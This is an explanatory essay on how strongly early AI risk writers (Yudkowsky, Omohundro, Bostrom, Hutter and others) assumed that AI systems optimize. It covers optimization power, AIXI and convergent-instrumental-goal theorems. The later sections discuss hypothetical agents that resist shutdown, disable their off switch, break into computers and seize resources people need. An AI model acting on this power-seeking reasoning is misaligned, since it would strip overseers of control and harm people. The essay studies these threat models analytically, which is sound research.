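# How strongly early AI risk writings (2000–2015) assumed AI systems optimize

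## Two places where an AI system can optimize

Between 2000 and 2015, a small number of researchers and philosophers argued that artificial intelligence much more capable than people could cause a global catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Most of them expected the danger to come from machines that pursue some goal very effectively and use up the resources people need to live, rather than from malice. One example comes from the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) imagined systems that harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because they can achieve their goals better by using it for something other than keeping humans alive.

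Optimization means finding, among many options, one that scores highly by some standard. Critics writing since neural networks came to dominate the field object that the early authors assumed far too much of it. They say the old arguments rest on the belief that training finds the best possible solution to whatever objective the engineers chose, and so produces a flawless maximizer. Real training doesn't guarantee this. It is easy to misjudge whether the early authors thought it did, because with an AI system, optimization can happen in two places: the process that builds the system, and the search that the system itself carries out when it runs.

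### Building a system and running it

An objective, in either place, is the quantity that scores the options, whether these are outcomes, plans or whole candidate systems. Training is any automated process that builds or adjusts a system by scoring its behaviour. The dominant method today is gradient descent. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its training data, so a low loss means a high score. Gradient descent repeats one small step:

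θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η is a small step size, so each step moves the parameters slightly from their current values in a direction that lowers the loss.

The global optimum is the highest-scoring option among all possible ones, which here means the θ with the lowest loss. The update rule isn't a search for it, because the rule uses only the slope at one point and never compares that point with distant ones. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, going downhill still leads to the global optimum. But the loss of a large neural network has no such simple shape, and engineers normally stop when the results are good enough or the money runs out. Artificial evolution, which copies the higher-scoring candidates in a population with random changes, isn't generally guaranteed to find the global optimum in any realistic time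 either.

A system optimizes at run time when it searches for actions or plans that score well by its goal. A satellite-navigation program does this whenever it compares routes, and its programmers can write that search directly, without training the program.

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, shows how far apart the two can lie. To choose a move the program went through its legal moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a limited depth. At the edge of this tree an evaluation function E gave each position a number, roughly a weighted sum of features such as material and king safety. The program then worked back to the present position s:

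V(s) = max V(s′) if Deep Blue is to move, and min V(s′) if the opponent is

Here s′ ranges over the positions one move further on, and V equals E where the search stops. Deep Blue played the move that led to the highest value. The real machine followed some lines deeper and cut others short, and it searched about 100 to 200 million positions a second.

Deep Blue was a strong optimizer at run time, but its construction had not reached an optimum of any kind. IBM's engineers set many of the evaluation function's weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and fitted others with automated tools. The result was certainly not the best possible evaluation function. A perfect one would give the true result of every position under best play, so a program that had it would need to look only one move ahead. Deep Blue's extensive search was useful because its evaluation was imperfect. Even with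 that search, it did not play perfectly, as Kasparov's win in the first game of the match showed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, and his colleagues observed that nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue whether it will beat Kasparov, though inspection might show that it searches the game tree for winning positions rather than losing ones. In an earlier blog post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that it is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. He thought it useful to call a process "optimizing" when we can predict it better from its goals than from its internal details.

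A chess program's search picks strong moves whether the goal of winning belongs to the program or to the people who built it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), Responsible Intelligent Systems' critique of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that the goals belong to the program's makers and not to its search, whether they used hand-written rules, neural networks or evolutionary techniques. That may well be right about minds, but the critique also allows that talk of an AI's goals is a useful way to describe algorithms. Yudkowsky had already responded to the general objection that an AI is merely mechanical, writing that "you are still dead" if its actions wipe out humanity.

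### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about this subject often fail to distinguish three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The training-optimum claim is that training finds the system that scores best on the training objective. Goal inheritance is the claim that a trained system's own goal will be the objective it was trained on. Strong pursuit is the claim that the running system searches hard and effectively for ways to reach a goal, whatever it is and wherever it came from.

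When a straight line is fitted to house prices by least squares, the loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with a suitable step size gets arbitrarily close to the best line. For practical purposes, the claim that training reaches an optimum is true in this case. But the trained model is only a slope and an intercept. It does not search for anything, and it has no goal, inherited from training or otherwise.

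Deep Blue has strong pursuit and neither of the other two. Its engineers wrote the aim of winning into the search. They fitted some weights to the games of human masters, but that fitting optimized for agreement with the masters, not for winning.

A program can inherit the goal of its training without pursuing it well. For example, developers might train a small program to leave mazes but stop the training early. The program might end up with an internal marker for the exit and prefer moves that bring it nearer, looking only one step ahead. It would have inherited the goal, but it would move back and forth in dead ends, and many other programs would score better.

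Now suppose that the exit in every training maze is a green door, and that training produces a robot that plans excellent routes to green doors. Its training score is perfect. So is the score of a robot that plans routes to exits. Both sit at the global optimum, which means that the training-optimum claim can be true while goal inheritance fails, and nobody will notice until someone paints a cupboard green. (Later authors call the training process here a base optimizer, and a trained system that itself searches a mesa-optimizer.)

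A system can also pursue a goal strongly while falling well short of perfection. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* was a Toyota Corolla. The car is not optimal, since some other arrangements of the same atoms would be faster and safer, but it is optimized, since nearly all the others would not be a car at all. He turned this idea into a measure in bits, optimization power, which he developed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He also wrote that nobody can perfectly maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted value of an action's outcomes, outside small and formal domains, and he treated doing so as an ideal to approximate.

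### The texts and the machines their authors had in view

A fairly small group of people wrote the disputed texts. Yudkowsky published from 2001 to 2015, much of it as blog posts. Omohundro presented his argument about "basic AI drives" in papers and talks in 2007 and 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote on the subject from 2003, starting with a short paper on machine ethics, and published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. MIRI's staff wrote a series of technical and popular papers. Marcus Hutter and his students worked on AIXI, an uncomputable mathematical model of an agent that chooses optimally. Bill Hibbard proposed a design for safe superintelligence in 2001 and argued with Yudkowsky about it for years. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a brief warning about misstated objectives in 2014.

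Early writers on AI risk mostly pictured a designed agent with a goal written into it. Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes an agent that takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions. In between are a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function that assigns values to those outcomes. The designer supplies the utility function, and training plays no part. Yudkowsky and colleagues had a similar machine in mind when they hoped for strong guarantees about an agent's motivations, reasoning that code runs on almost perfectly deterministic chips. But they also suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking questions. Muehlhauser (2012), also from MIRI's circle, defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient optimization across many domains. This definition describes the running agent, however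 it came to exist.

Other passages make broader claims. Omohundro (2008) listed neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers, expert systems and several other architectures, and claimed that his arguments applied to all of them if they were powerful enough. In a conference talk on the same material, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system, whatever it was made of, as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Because this definition assumes goal pursuit from the start, the arguments that follow need no theory of training, but the definition also gives no reason to expect that a trained neural network would meet it.

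Hibbard had used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward signal, to describe AI. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he complained that Yudkowsky had mistaken it for a particular algorithm, feed-forward neural networks, when it was only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means.

The line between building and running an AI system blurs when a running system rewrites itself, a case that mattered a good deal to these authors. Omohundro counted changes to a system's own software and hardware among the actions it could take, so its run-time search can include how to rebuild itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is beneficial. They called these self-improvements provably optimal under certain assumptions, but presented the machines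 as "theoretical toy systems". The optimality comes from proof, not from fitting a network to data.

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared the early faith in neural networks trained by backpropagation, the usual method of computing the gradient, to alchemy. But the same chapter describes a path to disaster through an "accretion of working algorithms" that researchers build up without understanding how the whole works. That description fits a large trained network better than a hand-built planner. The danger it describes is that the builders wrongly believe their AI will be friendly, and it does not involve an optimum.

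Most of these texts were written before deep learning became prominent in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Superintelligence* came out later, and its chapter on how to give a machine values considers evolutionary selection and reinforcement learning as well as explicit coding, so its date is less of an excuse than it is for the earlier texts.

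### The criticism at full strength

The objection that gradient descent misses the global optimum is weak on its own, because a defender can reply that Deep Blue optimized without playing perfect chess. The objection is stronger when posed as a dilemma.

If the early arguments concern designed agents, with goals that programmers wrote, they may be sound, but they describe machines that the leading companies do not build. Engineers now train large networks without writing a utility function into them. If the arguments are also meant to cover trained systems, something has to give the system a strongly pursued goal, and training looks like the only candidate. The argument then needs a link between the training objective and the finished system's aims. The claim that training reaches the optimum of its objective does not provide one, because gradient descent moves by local steps, and where it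 ends up depends on the starting point, the data, the architecture and the learner's inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well). The claim that the system inherits the objective as its own goal is no safer. The objective changes the network's parameters, but the finished network need not represent the objective or pursue it. Turner (2024) makes this point about reward in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describing reward as setting the strength of parameter updates. On this view, the early authors could depend on both claims without stating either.

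That argument is serious, but it has a gap. Engineers may deliberately make a system that pursues goals, either by training it to do so or by wrapping a trained network in a planning program. Strong goal pursuit would then be intended, not an accident of training. It is also not obvious that the early authors thought blind optimization processes worked well. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that his own mind was not an optimizer of the kind described. The reply, evidently Yudkowsky's, conceded that not all minds are good optimizers and that humans in particular are "hacks". Someone who thinks natural selection produced hacks is very unlikely to believe that it finds the best possible mind.

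### Four questions for a passage

Readers therefore have to examine the dispute one passage at a time. For each passage, they can ask which process optimizes, for what objective, how strongly the author assumes it optimizes, and how much optimization the conclusion requires. The last question is easy to skip, but an author may write "maximize" out of habit when "pursue fairly well" would support the same conclusion, or may use weaker wording in an argument that still requires an optimum.

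In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky applied his new view of AI to a design of his own from 1997. He concluded that it would have converted everything in its reach into generic tools, such as computers without programs to run. The optimizing process here is the running system, and the objective is whatever that design's goal system amounted to. His claim that an optimizer with the right utility function "would steer the future anywhere" is much stronger than his conclusion requires, since a machine merely far better than people at acquiring resources would leave them in the same trouble. Facts about gradient descent don't bear on this passage, and a critic would do better to ask whether anyone is likely to build such a machine.

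Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that evolutionary pressures on AIs would select for values that maximize reproductive fitness, and that such AIs would rather spend resources on reproduction than on supporting humans. Two processes optimize here, first selection among the candidates and then the surviving AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the objective of selection as the AI's own values, which is very nearly goal inheritance. Their argument doesn't require the training-optimum claim, because even if fitter AIs were possible, the conclusion would follow as long as the surviving AIs cared a good deal about reproduction and hardly at all about people.

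## How the early texts measured optimization

Whether an author assumed too much optimization depends partly on what counts as a lot of it, and Yudkowsky's optimization power puts a number on that. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he takes the outcome that a process achieved and counts the possible outcomes that rank at least as high by the process's own preferences. He then compares this number with the number of all possible outcomes:

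optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits, by dividing the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved and taking the base-2 logarithm. For an outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the possibilities, the ratio is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so the process exerted 10 bits of optimization. If there are 2²⁰ possible outcomes (just over a million) and the process reaches the single best one, it exerted 20 bits. When some outcomes are more likely than others to occur by chance, Yudkowsky replaces the count with a measure that weights each outcome by its probability without an optimizer.

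The global optimum is only the highest point on this scale, and a process can be very powerful without coming near it. Among 2²⁰ outcomes without ties, the second best earns 19 bits and the 1,024th best earns 10. If a process exerts 60 bits in a space of 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, random draws would do as well about once in 10¹⁸ tries, yet roughly a trillion outcomes are as good or better. This matters for the risk arguments because Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that a discussion of AI's global harms and benefits needs only a "powerful optimization process". He added that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could do neither much good nor much harm. Both remarks are about the amount of optimization and don't require the process to reach an optimum.

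He did not expect anyone to calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems. He called it, like expected utility maximization and Bayesian updating (revising probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants), a "gold standard" for judging practical methods. In the same passage he denied that we can do "actual expected utility maximization in our planning". "We" presumably means people, so a machine might still do better. But he also wrote in *Optimization* that perfect maximization is impossible outside small and formal domains, which leaves much less room for such a machine.

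The formula also needs a preference ordering, which someone has to supply. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that without some limit on which preferences are believable, any behaviour could count as optimizing something. Yudkowsky returned to his test of prediction, adding that the guess about preferences has to help predict the results before they are known. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" already predicts every result, and attributing a preference to the coin doesn't improve the prediction.

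### What the bits leave out

Some readers thought the measure was badly named. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, noted that it doesn't account for trials, time or resources, so the "best" algorithm will usually be an exhaustive search. A program that checks all 2²⁰ outcomes one by one scores the same 20 bits as a program that finds the answer directly.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had a different objection, that the size of the target relative to the space does not measure how hard the target is to hit. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of maximizing y = −|x|, where |x| is the distance of x from zero. Adding dimensions or widening the range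 raises the number of bits without making the problem harder. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a very high score, even though nobody would call it a powerful mind.

Least-squares fitting supports his point. If a computer stores the slope and intercept of a line with 32 binary digits each, there are 2⁶⁴ possible lines, and a routine that picks the best one exerts 64 bits of optimization. The resulting line is harmless, and all 64 bits measure the fitting that produced it.

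Yudkowsky replied that Legg was conflating how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. To a sufficiently superior programmer, writing Deep Blue might be as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence, but the program would still win its games. He kept to this distinction when a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. The first is to write a string in which no two neighbouring bits are equal. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, even though a few lines of code can produce one. The second is to write a file that plays as a pleasant song, which is much harder but counts as fewer bits because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky said the first task looks easy because the reader has already found the short program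 that solves it. Someone who could only try strings at random, and learn whether each one passed, would find the first task harder.

The reply is a fair defense of the measure as a description of how improbable a result is without an optimizer. But he had introduced the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and Legg was right that it doesn't do that by itself.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, added in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He thought an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the problem determines how much better a harder-to-find solution can be. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions score at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99,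 and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

Armstrong also described a program that must print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ possible outcomes, which counts as about 33 bits of optimization. With a twenty-digit printer, the same output counts as about 66 bits.

The measure can also understate how dangerous a system is. One commenter imagined an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses the sun in machinery to make sure the coin is gone. The machinery is what makes this AI alarming, but the score doesn't count it because the AI's preference ordering covers only the coin. A system's score therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

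### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he suggested measuring as optimization power divided by the resources used. He called this "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue. By this standard evolution is stupid, because it needs millions of species and enormous stretches of time to do what engineers do with far fewer resources. Muehlhauser adopted the definition because, if two agents shape the world equally well, the one that needs much less computation seems more intelligent.

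The division is rough. Hanson objected that "resources" covers many different inputs, such as time, memory and materials, and that describing how output varies with each would be more realistic. Tyler's point about time is less damaging if the score belongs to a whole system, including the program, its hardware and its power supply, rather than to an algorithm. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant noted that if somebody will smash an AI in a year and it spends that year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

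The risk arguments depend on how powerful a machine is, because a wasteful machine in a huge data centre could do as much damage as an efficient one on a laptop. Efficiency matters for forecasts, since it helps determine how soon someone could afford a machine that powerful.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) addressed the problem of the single task by scoring an agent over every task that a computer could simulate. Their informal definition is that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version in *Universal Intelligence* is a weighted sum:

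Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything seen so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments that give a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments therefore count more. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

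This measure is also a matter of degree. An agent raises its score by earning more reward in any environment, and it can score well without being the best in any of them. Like Yudkowsky's bits, the formula has no term for computing time. Yudkowsky liked the informal version, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he chose it from 71 definitions that Legg had collected, along with one by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that requires only "an adequate solution" in an immense search space.

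The weights are contentious. K(μ) depends on the programming language, or more exactly the universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), used to define program length. A perverse choice of machine could give a short program to any environment that suits a favoured agent. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased without a constraint on this choice. He also proved a "no free lunch" theorem for a finite version, showing that no agent beats another on an average that weights all environments equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses) to justify the weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that Υ is computable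 only asymptotically, so a practical test has to estimate it.

### AIXI

The measure grew out of AIXI, which Hutter had devised several years earlier. AIXI chooses its action at step k by this rule:

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each a is an action, each o an observation and each r a reward, and m is the last step whose reward counts. The innermost sum runs over every program q that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. "Argmax" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.

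AIXI's rule is easiest to read from the inside out. For each complete possible future, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce its past experience and would also produce that future. It multiplies this total by the sum of the rewards still to come in that future. Then it works backwards to the present, as Deep Blue did, choosing the action with the highest value at each of its own moves. At each reply, AIXI adds up the weighted values of all the possibilities, whereas Deep Blue assumed that its opponent would choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue.

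AIXI does all of this at run time. It learns by dropping programs from the sum when they fail to match what it has seen, but it has no parameters for gradient descent to adjust and no training phase that could stop short of an optimum. It is optimal by definition, because the definition selects actions with an argmax. An author who reasons about AIXI therefore makes no claim about training, including whether training finds the best system.

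Even AIXI is optimal only in the sense that it makes the best bet given its assumptions, which doesn't guarantee the best result. *The New AI* describes an agent of this type as self-optimizing, meaning that its average reward approaches that of an agent who knew the true environment from the start. This holds only for classes of environments in which some single agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose one door leads to reward forever, another leads to none, and there is no way back. If two possible worlds differ only in which door is which, any agent that has to choose blindly fails in one of them, so AIXI may fail too.

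No physical machine can run the rule, since it sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) built a bounded version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and length l, but its computing time grows as t · 2^l. With l at 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times t. *2006* (2007), a history of the field, calls AIXI practically infeasible and presents it as a standard for judging scaled-down approaches.

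### Whether the risk arguments need the ideal agent

Few of the early risk arguments use AIXI, an agent that considers every possible program, as a premise. The main exception is the argument that AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own reward signal, which starts from the definition of the model. Omohundro reasoned instead from goal-seeking systems of many architectures. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) follows him, arguing that artificial agents would have no reason to share human motives such as lust for power, but that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm clarify what they mean by intelligence, then draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue, without relying on AIXI, that human values are hard to specify.

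AIXI would also be an awkward premise for much of this literature. In its formula, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations, but its own computation takes place outside that environment. AIXI therefore cannot represent rewriting its own code, which Omohundro and Yudkowsky both thought important. It works better as a limiting case of goal pursuit, with every practical restriction removed.

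A limiting case is useful only if agents short of the limit behave similarly, and whether they do depends on the conclusion. Suppose an agent draws n plans at random and carries out the one that best serves its goal. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 takes resources that people need, and that every such plan beats every plan that doesn't. An agent that draws 100 plans will choose a harmful one about 10 per cent of the time. One that draws 10,000 will do so more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although its choice is typically only about 13 bits better than chance. In this respect it behaves almost exactly like an agent that compares all the plans there are. If only one plan in a trillion is harmful, the same agent will hit on one about once in 100 million attempts, and the ideal agent is a very poor guide to what it will do. (Quantilizers, a later design that picks at random from a top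 fraction of the options, try to make use of this difference.)

The early texts' broad claim about resources is of the first type if plans to acquire resources are common and easy to think of. Predictions that a system will choose some bizarre plan because it scores highest are of the second type and require much more optimization. Real planners don't draw plans at random, and a system trained on human examples might come across harmful plans more or less often than chance would suggest.

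The calculation also assumes an agent that ranks plans by a goal and acts on the best one it finds. A weak version of AIXI does this with fewer plans, while a fitted line doesn't do it at all. Hutter's mathematics cannot show which of the two a large trained network resembles more.

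## Why a capable agent would seek resources and resist shutdown

Omohundro gave the early literature its main argument that an agent with a harmless goal would grab resources and resist its owners. He also tried to show that many kinds of AI system would turn into such agents even if nobody had designed them that way. His *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) names four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

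### From a goal to the drives

The argument starts from a system that has a goal and can act on the world, including on itself. In the Self-Aware Systems talk, Omohundro pointed out that a change that makes the system learn faster benefits it for the rest of its existence, while one that accidentally alters its goal does harm for just as long, judged by its current goal. So the system has a reason to study its own workings before it changes them. It also has a reason to clarify its goal, because its makers may have left the goal implicit in some complicated algorithm. To reach these conclusions, the system needs only some ability to model the effects of its actions and reason about them.

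Realistic systems will have conflicting goals. If a chess robot's owners also want it to play checkers, it has to decide how to trade one game off against the other. A utility function settles this. To argue that systems would end up with one, Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in economics. According to the theorem, an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some probabilities, can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Wherever the traveller is, another city seems better, so they keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel.

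Omohundro expected a system that could inspect its own design to remove even weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, provided the repairs didn't take too many resources. Rivals in a market or in nature exploit only the mistakes they have found, so competition alone wouldn't force these repairs.

Omohundro argued that these drives follow from an agent's utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) includes the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It would also try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Money and computing power would help it win, so it would have a reason to rob banks and break into computers, and nothing in its utility function counts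 against doing so. Omohundro recognized some exceptions. A very poor system might sell changes to its goals, and an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge to make its threats believable.

Omohundro extended the argument to neural networks and genetic algorithms "as long as they are sufficiently powerful". This condition is about what the finished system can do, so a network can meet it even if another network would have scored better in training.

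The argument does assume much optimization later, when the system is running and improving itself. Omohundro said in the talk that almost every sufficiently powerful system would "converge on a particular architecture" through learning and self-improvement, a strong prediction about the end of a long process. But he expected systems to approach the ideal rather than reach it. In the 2013 text, a powerful enough system should aim to "closely approximate the optimal rational behavior for its level of resources".

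"Responsible Intelligent Systems" interprets Omohundro as writing about existing kinds of AI, which would mean that we have to fear even simple chess algorithms. But Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which rules this reading out. Deep Blue searched only over chess moves, so it could not consider a plan to stop its operators from unplugging it. The chess robot was still an unfortunate example, because a chess program can become far stronger at chess without gaining a wider range of actions, and "sufficiently powerful" doesn't make clear which kind of power Omohundro meant.

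### Bostrom's two theses and Armstrong's efficient agent

Bostrom generalized the point about useful subgoals in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Thorstad (2026) quotes his instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before criticizing it. According to the thesis, attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of realizing its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom took this to imply that these goals "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis doesn't require an agent to find the optimal plan, because other plans can also raise its chances.

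Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report in *Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom understood intelligence as skill in searching for "instrumentally optimal plans and policies". "Optimal" here describes the plan the agent is looking for, and a skilled searcher can look for the best plan but find one that is merely good, as Deep Blue did.

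In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. He used "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" interchangeably. He defined an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations, and wrote that neural networks and evolved algorithms "certainly qualify". He also gave an informal test for goals. If an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, such as making ice cream whatever the circumstances, that outcome is one of its goals.

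Armstrong noted that the thesis is trivially true of a program with a replaceable utility function, since its designers can swap in any function. For the harder cases, he assumed that his agents were not expected utility maximizers. He used AIXI to prove that an agent with any measurable goal can exist in theory, then moved on to agents that could exist in the physical world.

Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis requires only that, for any given goal, some course of training would work. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal, he argued, must believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train an efficient agent to follow it, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong also considered what would happen if designers failed to give an AI the goal they intended. He saw no reason to expect such systems to settle on a few shared goals, because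 accidents and faulty implementation might scatter their goals over a much wider range. That comes close to denying goal inheritance. He thought the practical relevance of orthogonality for AI designers was "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### A model in which the agent chooses optimally

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's reasoning into theorems, and their model does assume an optimal agent. Its universe has n regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it puts into a region limit what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions, s₁ to sₙ:

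U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible strategy makes U highest, or one of them if several tie.

The main theorems concern a region i that matters little or not at all to the agent, which could be the region where people live. Let u be the most the agent can get from the other regions without outside resources, and let v be what some strategy gets from them with resources taken from region i. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent assigns to possible states of region i itself. Suppose also that taking the resources pays for itself, as solar panels eventually return the energy spent on making them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i if

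v > u + Δ

For an agent that is indifferent to the region, Δ is zero, so any gain at all is enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe divided into regions, each a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It values 1s in every region but one. As long as the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent does value 1s there, it still leaves at most one 0, because it burns nearly every bit or sets it to 1. People who wanted some other pattern of bits would lose it in either case.

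The agent in the model trades, but only when trade brings in more than seizing the resources would. This is also a reply to Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that powerful systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals.

The proof compares strategies. One that leaves region i alone gets at most u from the other regions. Another takes the resources and gets v, which exceeds u by more than region i could make up. The first strategy is therefore not optimal, and an agent that always acts optimally won't choose it. The comparison shows that a better strategy exists, but predicting that the agent will carry one out requires the assumption of optimality, because otherwise the agent might never think of it.

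Benson-Tilsen and Soares called literal maximization intractable in any realistic environment, and wrote that assuming it amounts to assuming a more or less omniscient agent. Their theorems may therefore be of little use for predicting which strategies a particular bounded algorithm will find. They were confident only that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer would very probably strip the region of resources too, if it could work out how. Shutdown is harder to model, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. To represent the agent's death, the modeller has to add a special rule, such as one that leaves the agent with only ineffective actions once certain regions enter certain states.

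The proof also supports a weaker conclusion that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. A strategy that takes nothing from region i can score at most u plus the region's own highest value, so an agent that scores more has taken something from the region, even if its score is far from the best possible. If u is 10, v is 15, and region i is worth between 0 and 2, leaving the region alone scores at most 12, while the best strategy scores at least 15. An agent that scores 13 has taken resources from the region despite falling well short of the optimum. Whether any real system would score above 12 depends on its abilities, which the theorems don't address.

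### Two plans are enough

An agent can seek resources and resist shutdown, as Omohundro predicted, with almost no optimization. Suppose it thinks of two plans for a task. The first succeeds with probability 0.6. The second, in which the agent starts by acquiring extra computers and disabling its off switch, succeeds with probability 0.9. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.9, so the agent chooses the second plan. There may be a thousand better plans it never considered. If a random choice would be equally likely to pick either plan, choosing the better one counts as one bit of optimization. The agent's estimates can also be inaccurate, since it will still rank the plans correctly if each estimate is off by less than 0.15.

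But the agent must have a goal over outcomes, so that it values plans for their results. A program that answers each input with a fixed response doesn't compare the two plans, even if its responses usually get the task done. The agent must also consider the second plan, which requires some knowledge of computers, off switches and its own dependence on both. Showing that training misses its optimum doesn't stop the argument at this point, because a critic would have to dispute one of these conditions or show that something else in the agent's goals would outweigh the extra 0.3.

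### Whether coherence gives a system goals

Omohundro's definition of an AI includes having a goal. Some readers have instead tried to derive goal-directed behaviour from the expected utility theorem. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument, inspired by Omohundro and a later text by Yudkowsky, that we should expect very capable AI systems to behave as if they maximize expected utility.

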